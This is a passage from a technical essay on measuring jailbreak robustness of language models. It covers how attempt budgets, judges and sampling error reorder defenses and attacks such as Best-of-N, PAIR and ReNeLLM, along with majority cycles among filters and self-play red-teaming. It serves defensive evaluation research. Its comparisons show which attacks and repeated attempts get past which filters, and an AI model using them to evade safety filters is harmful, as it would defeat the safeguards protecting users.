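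The filters seem to have had a fairly consistent order of difficulty. On a leaderboard from the second phase, five filters and a combination of all the defenses ranked in the same order on both target models, apart from one tie, although few teams had solved the versions with the stronger model. Two of the most successful teams from the first phase also reported that an attack that got past the language-model filter usually got past the other filters. But both said that spotlighting, which isn't a filter, needed a different approach. A team that had worked only on filters might therefore find spotlighting harder than another team at the same level would.

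An analysis would have to account for teams choosing which versions to try. It would also have to account for reused attacks, because eight successes with almost the same email are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. An analyst could use the released text and times to find many of these repeats, and to check whether a team that seems to specialize in one defense simply tried it last.

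## How attempts, judges and sampling error change a ranking

A team can look like a specialist in breaking one defense because it made more attempts against it, because a judge scored its results leniently, or because it was lucky. The same three factors can reverse the order of two defenses. A reversal caused by the number of attempts is real, since attackers differ in how often they can try. Reversals caused by a judge's mistakes or by chance are errors that a better judge or a larger test would remove.

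### How the number of attempts reorders defenses

Suppose defense A fails on 1% of attempts at every request, while defense B always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest. After N attempts per request, an attacker has succeeded on an average of 1 − 0.99^N of requests against A and 10% against B. A looks stronger through the tenth attempt, when the attacker has succeeded on 9.6% of requests against it, and weaker from the eleventh, when that share reaches 10.5%. After 100 attempts, the share is 63% for A and still only 10% for B.

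Both orders are correct, but for different attackers. A is harder for an attacker whose account gets blocked after five attempts, and B is harder for one who gets a hundred. Neither attacker can use a leaderboard to compare the defenses if it tests one with five attempts and the other with a hundred.

If all requests were equally hard under each defense, more attempts could not change the order, because 1 − (1 − p)^N rises with p for any N. The reversal happens only when some requests are harder than others. Successful attacks on B all fall on the same few requests, so further attempts don't succeed on any others. A defense that failed on 10% of attempts at every request would have the same average attack success rate per attempt as B, but it would fail on 65% of requests within ten attempts.

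Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, describes this with a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a trap until a random jolt carries it out, and deeper traps hold it longer. Each request has a barrier E, and an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E). The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then roughly the average, over all requests, of

exp(−N × e^(−E)).

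The barriers follow a bell curve, and its width determines the shape of the success curve. In the invented example below, the barriers have a mean of 4 under both defenses, so the median request succeeds on about 1.8% of attempts. Their standard deviation is 0.5 under one defense and 2 under the other.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken, narrow spread | Requests broken, wide spread |
|---|---|---|
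| 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 10 | 18% | 31% |
| 100 | 82% | 69% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 93% |

The wide spread includes some very easy requests, which succeed immediately, and some very hard ones, which take many attempts. Biroli therefore concludes that a wide spread makes a model weaker against a few attempts but safer against many.

Fitted on up to 100 variations of each of 400 requests, the trap model predicted the share of requests that two Qwen models would still withstand after up to 10,000 variations, with a typical error of about 23%. An earlier model with a different distribution of difficulty was off by 66% for one Qwen model and 95% for the other. But the trap model covers only attacks that vary a prompt at random, not adaptive ones. Biroli also adjusted the strength of the attack for each language model, so the fitted barriers cannot be used to rank the language models.

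At very large budgets, the size of the benchmark starts to matter. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly every request, the rest of the curve depends on the one or two hardest requests, and a different collection could easily change the order of the models.

### Equal success per attempt, unequal losses

Zhang and colleagues measured defenses similar to A and B, using SAGE as the self-check and Llama Guard 3 as the filter. The table gives the success rate per attempt and the number of requests broken within 100 attempts for the encoding attack with a fixed prompt.

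| Target and defense | Attempts that succeeded | Requests broken, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-check | 4.7% | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, filter | 5.1% | 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B, self-check | 0.2% | 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, filter | 4.4% | 10 |

On Llama, the filter and the self-check would have scored about the same in a test with one attempt per request. The filter let all 100 attempts through for 10 requests and none for 86, much like defense B. The self-check was closer to defense A, with successful attempts spread over many requests and a median of four per broken request.

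On Gemma, the self-check looks far stronger than the filter per attempt, since it stopped 99.8% of attempts and the filter stopped 95.6%. But the roughly 23 attempts that got past the self-check fell on 12 different requests, while the roughly 440 that got past the filter fell on only 10. The self-check's large advantage per attempt had therefore disappeared by the hundredth attempt. The difference of two requests is well within sampling error, so these results do not show that the self-check is the weaker defense against a persistent attacker.

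Repetition helps against SAGE because each new attempt also makes the target assess the request again. Zhang and colleagues tested this by setting the target's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words. On Llama, the number of requests broken fell from 59 to 16 under SAGE, but only from 21 to 13 under SelfDefend, which asks a separate model for the verdict. Changing an ordinary setting thus reduced a clear gap between the two defenses to a near tie. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same change turned a near tie (17 for SAGE and 20 for SelfDefend) into a clear lead for SAGE (1 and 16).

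The ranking of whole models changed less with the budget. Zhang and colleagues also attacked four models that had no added defense, randomly changing characters in each request.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% | 23.5% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 49.6% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.3% | 62.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 54.2% | 92% |

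Only Qwen and the larger Llama change places, and the gaps between them at 1 and 100 attempts are small enough to be due to chance. With the encoding attack, the larger Llama went from the easiest of the four models to break at one attempt (61% success, compared with 50% to 52% for the others) to the hardest at 100. But by then the attack had succeeded on at least 92 of the 100 requests for every model, and its total for the larger Llama was only three to five requests lower than for the others.

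### Attacks that change places under a new protocol

Changing the attempt budget can reorder attacks even more easily, because attacks use their attempts in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna, using 50 requests. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% with one answer per request. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% when it could run five searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers allowed DeepInception five answers per request and the rewriting attack only one search of up to five rounds, the rates became 66% and 16%.

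Both gaps exceed three standard errors, which is too large for the choice of requests to explain. The original order mostly reflected unequal test conditions. The new protocol isn't fully equal either, because the rewriting attack lost starting points as well as attempts and still made extra calls to the model to write and check its prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also ran each version only once.

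In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave every attack the same number of calls to the target. They followed eight attacks up to 100 calls. The table gives average success rates across five models for five of these attacks.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and nesting) | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP (branching search) | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
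| Best-of-N (random variation) | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming (varied strategies) | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR (one revised prompt) | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM leads at every budget, but PAIR ranks eighth at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. Seven of the 28 pairs among the eight attacks are in a different order at 100 calls than at one, so a test at either of those budgets would order most pairs correctly for the other.

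The order also depends on which resource the attacker needs to conserve. To succeed on 60% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target and about 17 to the model that writes its prompts, while PAIR needed 13 and about 7. An attacker with a strict limit on access to the target would therefore prefer ReNeLLM, but PAIR would be the better choice if writing prompts were the main expense.

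The same experiments show a small reversal between targets. Best-of-N broke requests sooner on average on Llama-3.1-70B than on Llama-3.1-8B (23.0 calls versus 27.4), but by the hundredth call it had broken fewer of them (93.0% versus 96.0%), so the two success curves must cross. A second collection of requests gave the same pattern, with a final gap of seven percentage points.

Repeated attempts also have to differ from one another. In an early version of their tests, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt 100 times to a target at temperature zero. The answers differed only because of tiny numerical variations in the software that ran the model, so the 100 attempts amounted to one. Each answer looked normal on its own, but counting the distinct answers reveals the problem immediately, and the researchers now recommend reporting that count for each target.

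### Instructions already in the conversation

A target may also have instructions from its operator, such as to act as a tutor or to be talkative. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only these instructions and reused the same attack prompts, testing five personalities on seven models with three attacks. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality led to a higher success rate than no personality.

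Some of these changes reverse the order of models. The table shows one attack's success rates on 50 requests against two sizes of Llama 2.

| Personality given to the target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 14% |
| Open | 14% | 38% |
| Conscientious | 58% | 14% |
| Extraverted | 16% | 18% |
| Agreeable | 10% | 6% |
| Neurotic | 44% | 22% |

The smaller model looks stronger when the models are given no personality and much weaker when they are given a conscientious one. The 44-point gap in the conscientious row is about five standard errors, so it isn't due to chance in which requests the researchers chose. The ranking therefore depends on the instructions as well as the models. Two laboratories that used different instructions and didn't report them could publish opposite rankings, each correct for the instructions used.

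No personality was consistently safe or dangerous. The conscientious one raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points for this attack, four for another and none for the third. The original wording of the agreeable personality lowered the success rate on Llama-2-13B from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. A single set of instructions is therefore weak evidence about a personality in general, even when the target's answers involve no randomness.

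### Judges that create a false crossing

Nguyen and colleagues used several judges to score eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into less widely spoken languages ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when the judge only checked for refusal phrases. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a language model graded whether the answers were specific and convincing. On Vicuna, 31 of 50 selected answers just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

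If r is the true success rate, a judge reports

t × r + f × (1 − r),

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Two attacks with different values of t and f can easily end up in the wrong order. But if t and f are the same for every defense under a given attack, and t is greater than f, the reported rate rises with the true one, and the defenses keep their order. A judge that overrates one attack equally against all defenses therefore cannot create a crossing between defenses.

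A false crossing requires errors that depend on the pairing of attack and defense. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 20% of requests under defense A and 30% under defense B. The judge's only mistake is to count a quarter of the second attack's failures under A as successes. The first attack's reported rates are then 20% and 30%, while the second's are 40% (20 + 0.25 × 80) and 30%. Defense A appears harder for the first attack and B for the second, although the two attacks have identical true success rates.

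Zhang and colleagues found errors of this kind with SemanticSmooth, a defense that paraphrases each request several times. They scored the same stored answers from Gemma with two judges. With the defense, random character changes succeeded on 41 requests instead of 62, according to the judge that checks whether an answer carries out the request. They succeeded on 99 instead of 70 according to WildGuard, a classifier that looks for harmful content or intent. The paraphrased answers often restated the harmful request, and WildGuard flagged the restatement. A developer relying on WildGuard would have concluded that SemanticSmooth made the model less safe.

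More attempts make a judge's false positives more damaging, because one mistake is enough to count a request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, independently each time, it would count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 failed attempts each. After 100 failed attempts each, it would count 63% as broken, so a perfect defense would look the same as defense A.

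This error can be large. Biroli checked a sample of answers by hand and found that only 14% of those flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% for another. He and colleagues scored their main comparison with Llama Guard 4, which is also a safety classifier, so false positives may account for some of the late rise of Best-of-N. They reported no human check that would show how much.

Scoring the same saved answers with two judges shows where a ranking depends on the judge, but not which judge is right. To find that out, people have to check a sample of answers from each combination of attack and defense. Zhang and colleagues checked their main judge against human labels on 100 answers, but those answers came from earlier tests, and none involved repeated attempts.

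### How large a gap has to be

Even with a perfect judge, the result depends on which requests happen to be in the test. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n requests is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

The standard error of a 30% success rate measured on 50 requests is 6.5 percentage points. For the difference between two such independent rates, it is about 9 points, so a 15-point gap could easily be chance. Evidence of a crossing requires two gaps in opposite directions, both larger than chance would produce. Making more attempts at the same 50 requests does little to reduce the error, because the sample of requests is no larger.

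Testing both defenses on the same requests can make a difference between them much easier to detect. Suppose an attack succeeds on 15 of 50 requests under defense A and 22 under defense B. If the samples were independent, these rates would differ by only about 1.5 standard errors. But if all 15 requests that succeeded under A also succeeded under B, the results differ on only seven requests, and A blocked the attack on all seven. If each defense had been equally likely to be the one that blocked the attack, a split this uneven in either direction would occur 1.6% of the time. If instead 7 requests succeeded only under A and 14 only under B, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 19% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, requires the result for each request, which many papers don't publish.

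Zhang and colleagues compared two attacks against Llama Guard 3, which succeeded on 16 and 13 requests. The first attack succeeded on 10 requests where the second failed, and the second succeeded on 7 where the first failed. If the attacks were equally effective, a split at least that uneven would occur 63% of the time, so the researchers did not treat the order as established.

Many papers estimate sampling error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the original requests at random and recalculating the result. This doesn't measure how much the results would change if the attacks were run again, as He and colleagues point out about their own intervals. When Zhang and colleagues reran one test of SAGE on Gemma with a different random starting point and different hardware, the success rate per attempt barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of broken requests fell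 from 15 to 8. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, luck largely determines how many different requests are broken.

Redrawing the attempts within each request as well can make the intervals less accurate. A request that broke once by luck may have no successes in the new sample, but a request that never broke cannot gain one, so the estimated rate tends to fall. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 requests with a 1% chance of success on each of 100 attempts, as in defense A. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate of 63.4% in only 4% of the simulations, because they were nearly always too low. The researchers therefore used only the lower ends of these intervals, as cautious minimums.

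Searching a large table for crossings produces false ones. Suppose that defenses A and B are equally strong, and that each of 20 attacks succeeds on 30% of requests on average against both. Each attack is tested on a separate sample of 50 requests for each defense. The chance that A appears stronger by at least 10 points against one or more attacks, and B appears stronger by at least 10 points against one or more others, is about 94%.

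The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Ten defenses form 45 pairs, so five attacks make 225 comparisons, and about 11 of these would pass the uncorrected threshold by chance. If success rates are near 30% and each is measured on an independent sample of 50 requests, a gap would have to reach about 34 points to pass the corrected threshold, so the correction would miss many real differences. Researchers can instead use half of the requests to find crossings and the other half to test only those crossings.

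Chance cannot explain most of the crossings between defenses in CASCADE's results. With five attacks and 100 requests per cell, two equally strong defenses would cross by at least 10 requests in each direction no more than about 12% of the time. Chance would therefore be expected to produce at most about 7 crossings among the 60 close pairs, but 31 pairs crossed.

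## Cycles among defenses and attackers

When attackers disagree about which defenses are harder to beat, a developer can rank two defenses by majority vote, but the vote can fail to rank three or more. In a majority cycle, most attackers find A harder than B, most find B harder than C, and most find C harder than A. In a cycle of adaptation, which happens over time, each new attack beats the current defense, but an old defense would have stopped it.

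Rock-paper-scissors, the usual example of a cycle, is a misleading model for cycles among defenses and cycles among attackers. Paper is played directly against rock, but two defenses are never used against each other, so one can compare them only through the attackers that target both.

### Majority cycles

The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles in elections in 1785. Here, each attacker votes between two defenses for the one it succeeds against less often. In the invented table, two of the three attackers find the filter harder than the self-check, two find the self-check harder than trained refusal, and two find the filter harder than trained refusal. The majority order from hardest to easiest is therefore filter, self-check, trained refusal, with no cycle. This is true even though six of the nine comparisons are crossed, meaning that two attackers rank two defenses in opposite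 orders.

Now suppose that the specialist's success rate against the filter rises from 20% to 50%, with everything else unchanged.

| Attacker | Order from hardest to easiest |
|---|---|
| Beginner | Filter, self-check, trained refusal |
| Persistent attacker | Self-check, trained refusal, filter |
| Specialist | Trained refusal, filter, self-check |

The specialist now finds trained refusal (40%) harder than the filter (50%), and so does the persistent attacker. The other two majorities are unchanged. Most attackers therefore find the filter harder than the self-check, the self-check harder than trained refusal, and trained refusal harder than the filter. Six of the nine comparisons are still crossed, so counting crossings would not reveal the cycle.

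Average success rates would not reveal the cycle either. They are now 30% for trained refusal, 31.7% for the self-check and 38.3% for the filter, which looks like an ordinary ranking. Averages can never form a cycle, because if A's average is lower than B's and B's is lower than C's, A's must be lower than C's. The same is true of Elo ratings and any other method that gives each defense a single score. The averages make the filter look like the easiest defense to break, although two of the three attackers find it harder than the self-check. To find a cycle, one has to take every pair of defenses and count how many attackers find each one harder.

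Majority cycles are much rarer than crossings. Three attackers can rank three defenses in 216 ways, and only 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. With a very large number of attackers who rank at random, the chance rises only to about 9%, so even random rankings usually produce a majority order for any three defenses.

Majority cycles are impossible if attackers differ in only one skill, as the 2PL model assumes. Under that model, any two defenses switch order of difficulty at most once as skill rises, so the attackers who rank the pair one way are all less skilled than those who rank it the other way. The larger group always includes the attacker with median skill. The majority therefore agrees with that attacker on every pair, and one attacker's success rates can't form a cycle. A majority cycle requires attackers to differ in at least two ways, such as how well they get past request filters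 and how well they get past answer filters.

### Cycles of adaptation

A cycle of adaptation needs only two attacks and two defenses. Suppose attack 1 beats defense X, so the developer replaces X with Y, which stops attack 1. The attacker then finds attack 2, which beats Y but fails against X. If the developer goes back to X, attack 1 works again.

In CASCADE's results, the perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 each stop a computed-text attack that often gets past the other. A developer who kept replacing one filter with the other could therefore cycle between being vulnerable to one attack and being vulnerable to the other. Keeping the old filter when adding the new one would avoid this cycle but block more harmless requests.

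*Rankings for Bipartite Tournaments via Chain Editing* (Singleton and Booth, 2021) studies two-sided contests like this one, in which students face exam questions or golfers face courses, but never each other. If every result is a win or a loss, the paper's ideal case is a perfect Guttman scale, and any departure from it means that two attackers each break a defense that stops the other. A cycle of adaptation needs this kind of crossing, which appears over time as attackers and developers respond to each other.

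Either kind of cycle can occur without the other. With a pass mark of 50%, the persistent attacker in the original invented table breaks the filter but not the self-check, and the specialist does the opposite. This makes a cycle of adaptation possible, although the table has no majority cycle. If the specialist's result against the filter rises to 50%, a majority cycle appears. A cycle of adaptation is then no longer possible at that pass mark, because the specialist breaks both defenses and the results form a perfect Guttman scale.

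Singleton and Booth also examine recovering a ranking from imperfect results by changing as few of them as possible until they form a perfect scale. There may be several equally good ways to do this. Their example with three players on one side and four on the other has four such ways, which lead to different rankings.

### The ordered and cyclic parts of a game

For games in which players meet directly, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to separate the part that ratings can explain from the rest. If P(i, j) is the chance that player i beats player j, then

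logit P(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j).

The rating r(i) is player i's average logit against all the players, and c(i, j) is whatever the ratings leave unexplained, which Balduzzi and colleagues call the cyclic component. In rock-paper-scissors the three ratings are equal, so the cyclic component accounts for everything. It is zero, and ratings alone are enough, only if every three players satisfy

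logit P(i, j) + logit P(j, k) + logit P(k, i) = 0.

According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), there is always exactly one way to separate the ratings from the cyclic part. With m players, the cyclic part has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 free parameters. For ten players that is 36, compared with nine for the ratings, so noise can easily look like cycles.

Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo by giving each player two extra numbers, x and y, and approximating the cyclic part by

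c(i, j) ≈ x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j).

The test used eight Go programs, including three that form a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that relies on evaluating positions, another that relies on choosing promising moves, and an older program called Zen.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-evaluating AlphaGo against move-choosing AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
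| Move-choosing AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against position-evaluating AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gets the likely winner wrong in two of the three matches, and the extended version gets all three right.

The name "cyclic component" is misleading, however, because the component need not contain any cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of games with a clear order that Elo gets wrong. For example, if player 1 beats each of the other two 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time, player 1 should rank first, but Elo ranks player 2 first because player 2 wins more games overall. The three logits around the loop add up to about 2.9 instead of zero, so the cyclic component is substantial even though no cycle exists.

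Bertrand and colleagues therefore propose a different split, into parts that are each either completely ordered or completely cyclic. They prove that at most one part can be ordered. If the largest part is the ordered one, they call the game mainly transitive, meaning that if player A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C.

The name "cyclic component" is even less apt for attacks on defenses. Balduzzi and colleagues also apply their method to programs that perform tasks, where the two sides are different kinds of things. The ratings are then average skill and average difficulty, and the cyclic component is what remains after subtracting them. For attacks on defenses, that remainder is the interaction between attacker and defense, including interactions that a change of scale would remove. A large cyclic component is therefore not evidence that defenses form cycles.

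### Spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's strength, and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. Strategies near the bottom lose to almost everything, and the few near the highest point beat almost everything. Most cycles lie in between, where many styles of play have different strengths and weaknesses.

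The cycles in the middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains one with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, though these are weak strategies that people would hardly ever play. They also measured the width of the spinning top in nine real games. They found a mix of strategies that no opponent can exploit, set those strategies aside, and repeated this with the rest. The number of strategies in each group indicates the width at that level.

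A program that trains only against its latest opponent may go around a cycle instead of improving. Bertrand and colleagues note that, to avoid this, the developers of a program for the strategy game StarCraft II had it play against all its predecessors.

The theory covers symmetric games, in which both players have the same options. Czarnecki and colleagues make an asymmetric game symmetric by having each player play both sides. For language models, this means forming teams of one attacker and one defense, and letting each team attack the other. If success depends only on skill minus difficulty, team i's advantage over team j in logits is

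[θ(i) − δ(j)] − [θ(j) − δ(i)] = [θ(i) + δ(i)] − [θ(j) + δ(j)].

Teams can form a cycle only if there are interactions between attackers and defenses, because otherwise each team has a single total strength. Such a cycle depends on particular combinations of attackers and defenses, so a developer choosing a defense would still have to look at the defenses separately.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) were early in applying these ideas to attacks on language models, in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They started from a three-billion-parameter model and trained a group of attackers and a group of defenders against each other for 15 rounds. The payoffs measured how harmful the defenders' answers were, and their variation grew at first and then shrank. They concluded that the contest has the shape of a spinning top and is strongly non-transitive in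 the middle.

The variance of payoffs doesn't measure cycles, though. Suppose the payoff is the attacker's skill minus the defense's difficulty, and two defenses have difficulties of 0 and 1. Early in training, two attackers have skills of 0 and 1. Later they have skills of 2 and 6, and at the end 8 and 9. The variance of the four payoffs rises from 0.5 to 4.25 and falls back to 0.5, but both attackers score higher against the first defense at every stage. Conversely, players that only cycled through rock, paper and scissors would produce payoffs with a constant variance.

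Other results from the same experiment look more like a single ranking. Against an untrained defender, attack success rose from 40% with an untrained attacker to 70% with the last trained attacker. Against an untrained attacker, training the defender reduced attack success from 40% to almost nothing. Ma and colleagues also compared models from their method with models trained against a single fixed opponent. All four pairings they report fit one ranking, in which their own attackers and defenders are the strongest.

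### Self-play in 2026

Self-play, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, is the natural place to look for cycles of adaptation. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the defender against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed defender. It also proves that if the defender has a safe answer to every prompt, such as a refusal, it never gives an unsafe answer at the game's equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has no comparable option because every choice loses to another.

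A model can be safe by refusing everything. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that a similar game has equilibria in which the defender refuses everything. Cycles of adaptation are therefore avoidable in principle, but they remain possible among defenses that must also keep the model useful.

The most relevant evidence comes from cross-play, which tests attackers from one stage of training against defenders from other stages. In controlled experiments separate from GPT-Red's training, OpenAI trained a different attacker together with one of its smaller GPT-5 models as the defender. Attack success repeatedly dropped when the defender learned to resist one kind of attack and recovered when the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues saw simple attacks early and more complex ones later, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning.

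Two results are good evidence that these ups and downs were not part of a large cycle in these experiments. First, the later attackers did better in cross-play against nearly every defender, including the early ones, although the cross-play covered only one kind of task. In a cycle, an old defender would have stopped a later attacker that beat the current defender, but still lost to an earlier attacker. That cannot happen if the later attacker is better against both defenders. Second, the defenders' resistance to attacks outside their training rose fairly steadily.

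A trained attacker can also keep its old attacks while learning new ones. Two fixed attacks might therefore form a cycle with two defenses even though successive versions of the attacker do not.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had attackers plant instructions in material that an AI agent read. They mixed earlier attackers and defenders into the training so that neither side would forget them. Against a common test attacker, the defender trained this way failed 25.8% of the time, and one trained only against current opponents failed 28.1% of the time. The small difference gives no sign that training without old opponents had caused serious cycling, but a test with one attacker could easily miss a weakness to a particular older attack.

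Zhang, Xiao and colleagues then trained the defender further on successful examples from stronger models and tested it with six attackers. The attackers succeeded 0.18% to 0.47% of the time, compared with 15% to 31% against a defender that had continued self-play instead, so the same defender was harder for all six. The order of the attackers varied with the defender, but each succeeded about six times at most against the stronger one, so chance could easily explain their order there.

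They also tested whether older attackers could still beat the final defender. Attacks succeeded in 0.25% of 1,187 cases after one attempt and in 4.97% after eight attempts by four earlier attackers. Some old attacks may have worked where newer ones would not, but eight attempts by a single attacker might also have raised the rate.

La Malfa and colleagues held a small tournament between two methods of self-play. Attackers trained with their own method succeeded on 17% to 18% of requests against the other method's defenders, while attackers trained with the other method succeeded on 6% against their defenders. The tournament cannot show a cycle between teams, because that would need at least three teams and it had only two. It also cannot show a crossing between the two trained defenders, because each faced only the other method's attackers.

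### Counting majority cycles

No published study appears to have counted majority cycles in a table of attacks and defenses. They can be counted in CASCADE's results for 12 defenses on Vicuna by treating each of the five attacks' rankings of the defenses as one vote. Of the 220 possible groups of three defenses, only three form cycles, while about 15 would be expected if the rankings were random.

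One of the three cycles consists of gpt-oss-safeguard filtering requests, Prompt Guard 2 filtering requests, and Llama Guard 3 filtering answers. Gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to beat than Prompt Guard 2 for three of five attacks, Prompt Guard 2 is harder than Llama Guard 3 for three of five, and Llama Guard 3 is harder than gpt-oss-safeguard for four of five. The other two cycles replace Llama Guard 3 with another answer filter, either GuardReasoner or WildGuard. A developer choosing among such defenses would need another rule, such as comparing their worst results.

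All three cycles depend on small differences. Prompt Guard 2 has its majority over Llama Guard 3 partly because the style instruction broke no requests under Prompt Guard 2 and four under Llama Guard 3. If those two results had been equal, the defenses would have tied and the cycle would have disappeared. Each of the other two cycles also depends on at least one gap of six requests or fewer out of 100. If an attack is counted toward a majority only when the gap is at least 10 requests, none of the 220 groups forms a cycle.

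That is the same minimum gap at which about half of CASCADE's close pairs of defenses crossed. The evidence for crossings is therefore strong, but the evidence for majority cycles consists of a few small differences in one table with five attacks. Cycles of adaptation are more plausible for fixed attacks, since the perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 already provide what such a cycle would need. The best cross-play evidence points against these cycles when attackers and defenders train together.

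## What a robustness score can claim

A developer has to choose one defense even if different attackers find different defenses hardest to beat. The usual way is to reduce each defense's results to a single number. The mean is the expected success rate of an attacker picked at random from those tested, the median is the middle attacker's rate, and the worst case is the most successful attacker's rate. In the invented table, with its beginner, persistent attacker and specialist, a different defense does best on each of these scores.

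| Score | Filter | Self-check | Trained refusal | Best defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28.3% | 31.7% | 30% | Filter |
| Median | 20% | 15% | 30% | Self-check |
| Worst case | 60% | 70% | 40% | Trained refusal |

If every attacker succeeds less often against defense A than against defense B, then A has a lower mean, median and worst-case success rate. The worst case is lower because the attacker that does best against A does even better against B. The median is lower because the attackers at or below B's median do even worse against A. The choice of score can therefore change the order of two defenses only if some attackers do better against A and others do better against B.

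Real results fall in between. These scores show how many of 100 requests succeeded under each of five attacks, for the six stronger defenses that CASCADE tested on Vicuna.

| Defense | Mean | Median | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard on requests | 18 | 3 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard on requests | 28 | 18 | 62 |
| WildGuard on answers | 30 | 24 | 65 |
| Llama Guard 3 on answers | 32 | 13 | 97 |
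| GuardReasoner on answers | 33 | 14 | 90 |
| Prompt Guard 2 on requests | 42 | 57 | 94 |

WildGuard on requests ranks first on all three scores. Llama Guard 3 ranks second by the median, fourth by the mean and last of the six by the worst case, because one attack succeeded on 97 requests and the other four succeeded on at most 39 each. All three scores put these six defenses ahead of CASCADE's six weaker ones, so a developer could pick the top defense and rule out the bottom half without deciding which score to use.

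### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack's success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial, which matters mainly as an estimate of how future patients will do. What a success rate estimates depends on what counts as a success, how common each harmful goal is among attackers, how researchers combine several attempts into one result, and the conditions of the attack, including the attackers' resources and knowledge. Comparing two rates is sound if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate measures its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity.

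One paper they examine fails the first condition. It reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The new attack collected 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while the older attack got a single answer. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent another benchmark's harmful requests, unaltered, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% worked at least once. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

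The second condition can fail even when the test is the same for every model. In one published comparison, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% when scored by a language model, which reverses the order. The requests can also be a problem. One benchmark has ten "harmful" requests about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them.

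A robustness score depends on who the attackers are, so a mean over beginners and a mean over experts estimate different quantities. If beginners and experts find different defenses harder to break, testing more requests will only make that difference more certain. A score should therefore come with a description of the attackers it represents.

If the ranking were consistent, a developer could expect two defenses to rank in the same order against a new group of attackers as against an earlier group, but only if the earlier group had tested both. In an earlier example, a weaker attacker succeeded 10% of the time against defense A and 20% against B, while a stronger attacker succeeded 50% of the time against A and 69.2% against B. A was harder for both attackers. But if only the stronger attacker tests A and only the weaker one tests B, the published success rates are 50% for A and 20% for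 B, which makes B look much better.

A fair test can use different attacks on different defenses. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures in English and French, but both must use the same definition. By the same reasoning, an adaptive attacker can write different prompts for each defense and still produce rates that can be compared, if the goals, budget and allowed knowledge are the same.

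### The case for the worst case

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should be judged by how it holds up against the strongest possible attacker. They follow the computer security convention of assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. On this view, a defense isn't secure if an attacker with a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within a day. The argument is most persuasive when a single success could do enormous harm, as with a biological weapon, or when an expert can pass a working attack on to thousands of beginners.

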